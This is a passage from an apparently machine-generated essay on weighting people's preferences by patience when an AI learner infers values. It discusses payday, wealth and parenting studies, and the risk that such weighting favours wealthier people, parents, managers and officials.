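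The difference of $10.60 is only about 2% of the $500, although it might have been larger if about 30% of the people assigned to answer before payday had not started the survey after it. The effect was clear among people without a credit card and half as large among people with one, which fits the explanation, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The study also covers a brief shortage that people knew would end, and years of poverty may have other effects.

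Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, favour a different account, in which money worries take up more of poor people's mental capacity as payday approaches. Carvalho and colleagues found no difference between their groups on several cognitive tests. Even if the worries make people short-sighted, giving them a permanently low weight would be a poor response, since the same person might earn a higher one the following week.

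### Patience and wealth in Denmark

A shortage of cash explains only part of the link between money and patience. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) measured the patience of about 3,600 middle-aged Danes using choices between sooner and later payments, and compared the results with official wealth records. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third. Patience predicted people's wealth rank about as well as education did, and half as well as their parents' wealth did.

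Wealth might make people patient, or patient people might save more and become wealthy. Epper and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the link between patience and wealth remained after they accounted for 70 other measures, including income and education. In a separate survey of 2,548 people aged 18 to 21, answers about patience predicted wealth some thirty years later. This is good evidence that patience contributes to wealth through saving, although researchers can't randomly assign patience to test this. The link was small and statistically insignificant among people with little money in reserve.

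Any scheme that gives patient people more weight will therefore give wealthier people more weight too, even if it measures patience perfectly. In Denmark, if the most patient third had a weight of 3, the middle third 2 and the least patient third 1, the weighted average wealth rank would rise by only about one percentile. But the most patient third had on average 215,000 kroner (about $33,000) more than the least patient third, which is roughly half the median person's wealth.

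If the scheme also wrongly treats an urgent need for cash as short-sightedness, it shifts even more weight toward richer people. The shift would matter most for decisions where rich and poor people's interests conflict. For example, people who always pay on time lose nothing from high late fees and may benefit if the fees keep other prices down. A learner that gave these people more weight because they are patient could conclude that high late fees are acceptable.

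Mill's plan to give educated voters extra votes might have a similar effect. In *Economic preferences predict higher-education choices*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues measured the attitudes of Danes aged 18 and 19 to time and risk before they chose their education. If patient people tend to choose more education, Mill's plan would give them more votes on average, and would favour wealthier people in the same way.

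### The case for parents

Parents have a better claim to extra weight than most people with authority. The economist Matthias Sutter and his co-authors ran experiments with over 2,000 members of 610 families and found that parents anticipated their children's present bias and tried to reduce it. More than half were willing to pay to override their children's choices. Parents who interfered steered their children towards more consistent choices rather than passing on their own present bias. This is better evidence of correcting short sight than the restrictions in Cologne, where deciders knew little about the recipients and did not loosen the restrictions when immediate money was no longer a temptation. Paying to interfere shows that parents are serious, but they could still be wrong.

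People may also be more patient when they choose for others in general. de Oliveira and Jacobson (2018), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, cite several studies in which people made more patient choices about money for others or for a charity than for themselves, and one in which they sometimes picked a healthier snack for someone else. A learner might therefore do better to watch what people choose for others, as with the parents who ate badly but fed their children well, than to give more weight to what people choose for themselves.

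The child's age matters too. *Parenting with Patience* (Del Boca, Flinn and colleagues, 2024) uses an economic model of the family that assumes children become more patient and depend less on their parents as they reach adolescence. If that is right, the extra weight given to the parent should shrink over time, until the child prefers dinner without any help.

A test of patience would not reliably show when a child has reached that point. In *Field Experiments on the Development of Time Preferences*, children chose between a small amount of candy at the end of the day and a larger amount the next day. A child who waits shows some foresight, but only over one night and with more candy as the reward.

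Parents' foresight can also fail when their own interests are at stake. *Parent Bias* (Lichand and Thibaud, 2020) studied how parents in Malawi planned to share consumption with their children. Almost a third planned to give their children more the further away the sharing was. As the time approached, many moved some of the children's share to themselves. Ordinary present bias cannot explain the changes they made while all the consumption was still in the future. A learner would reach different conclusions about what the children should get depending on whether it trusted these parents' early plans or their final decisions.

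### Managers and officials

Parents usually know their child well and care how the child's life goes. They were once children, so they have some experience of both sides of the decision. Their authority also ends, and the grown child can then say whether they used it well. A manager or official may have none of these advantages. An employer who sets working hours gains from long ones and may know as little about the staff as British non-claimants knew about claimants. Adults also do not grow out of being under someone's authority, so they may never be able to judge it freely.

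A manager or an official might still look further ahead than other people, because of training or because the job requires planning, but having the job is not evidence that they do. Someone can win a promotion by hitting this quarter's targets, and an official who faces an election next year has a reason to neglect what happens after it.

Many authorities also decide in groups, which may make them less patient. A policy brief from the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2024) describes an experiment in which 425 community health workers in Pakistan planned how to spread a task over three weeks, both individually and in randomly formed groups. The groups were more present-biased than the individuals, mostly because of their most present-biased member. This suggests that a committee of mostly far-sighted people can still make short-sighted plans, but the result applies only indirectly to boards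 and ministries because the workers were planning their own work and had no power over others.

A designer who wants to give managers' choices more weight could first test whether managers judge better for their staff than the staff do for themselves. A hospital could ask managers and nurses separately to choose between two rotas for the nurses, assign the rotas at random, and ask the nurses six months later which one they would keep. If the managers' choices matched the nurses' later answers more often than the nurses' own first choices did, that would be a reason to give managers more weight on rotas. The hospital would need a separate test before giving them more weight on pay.
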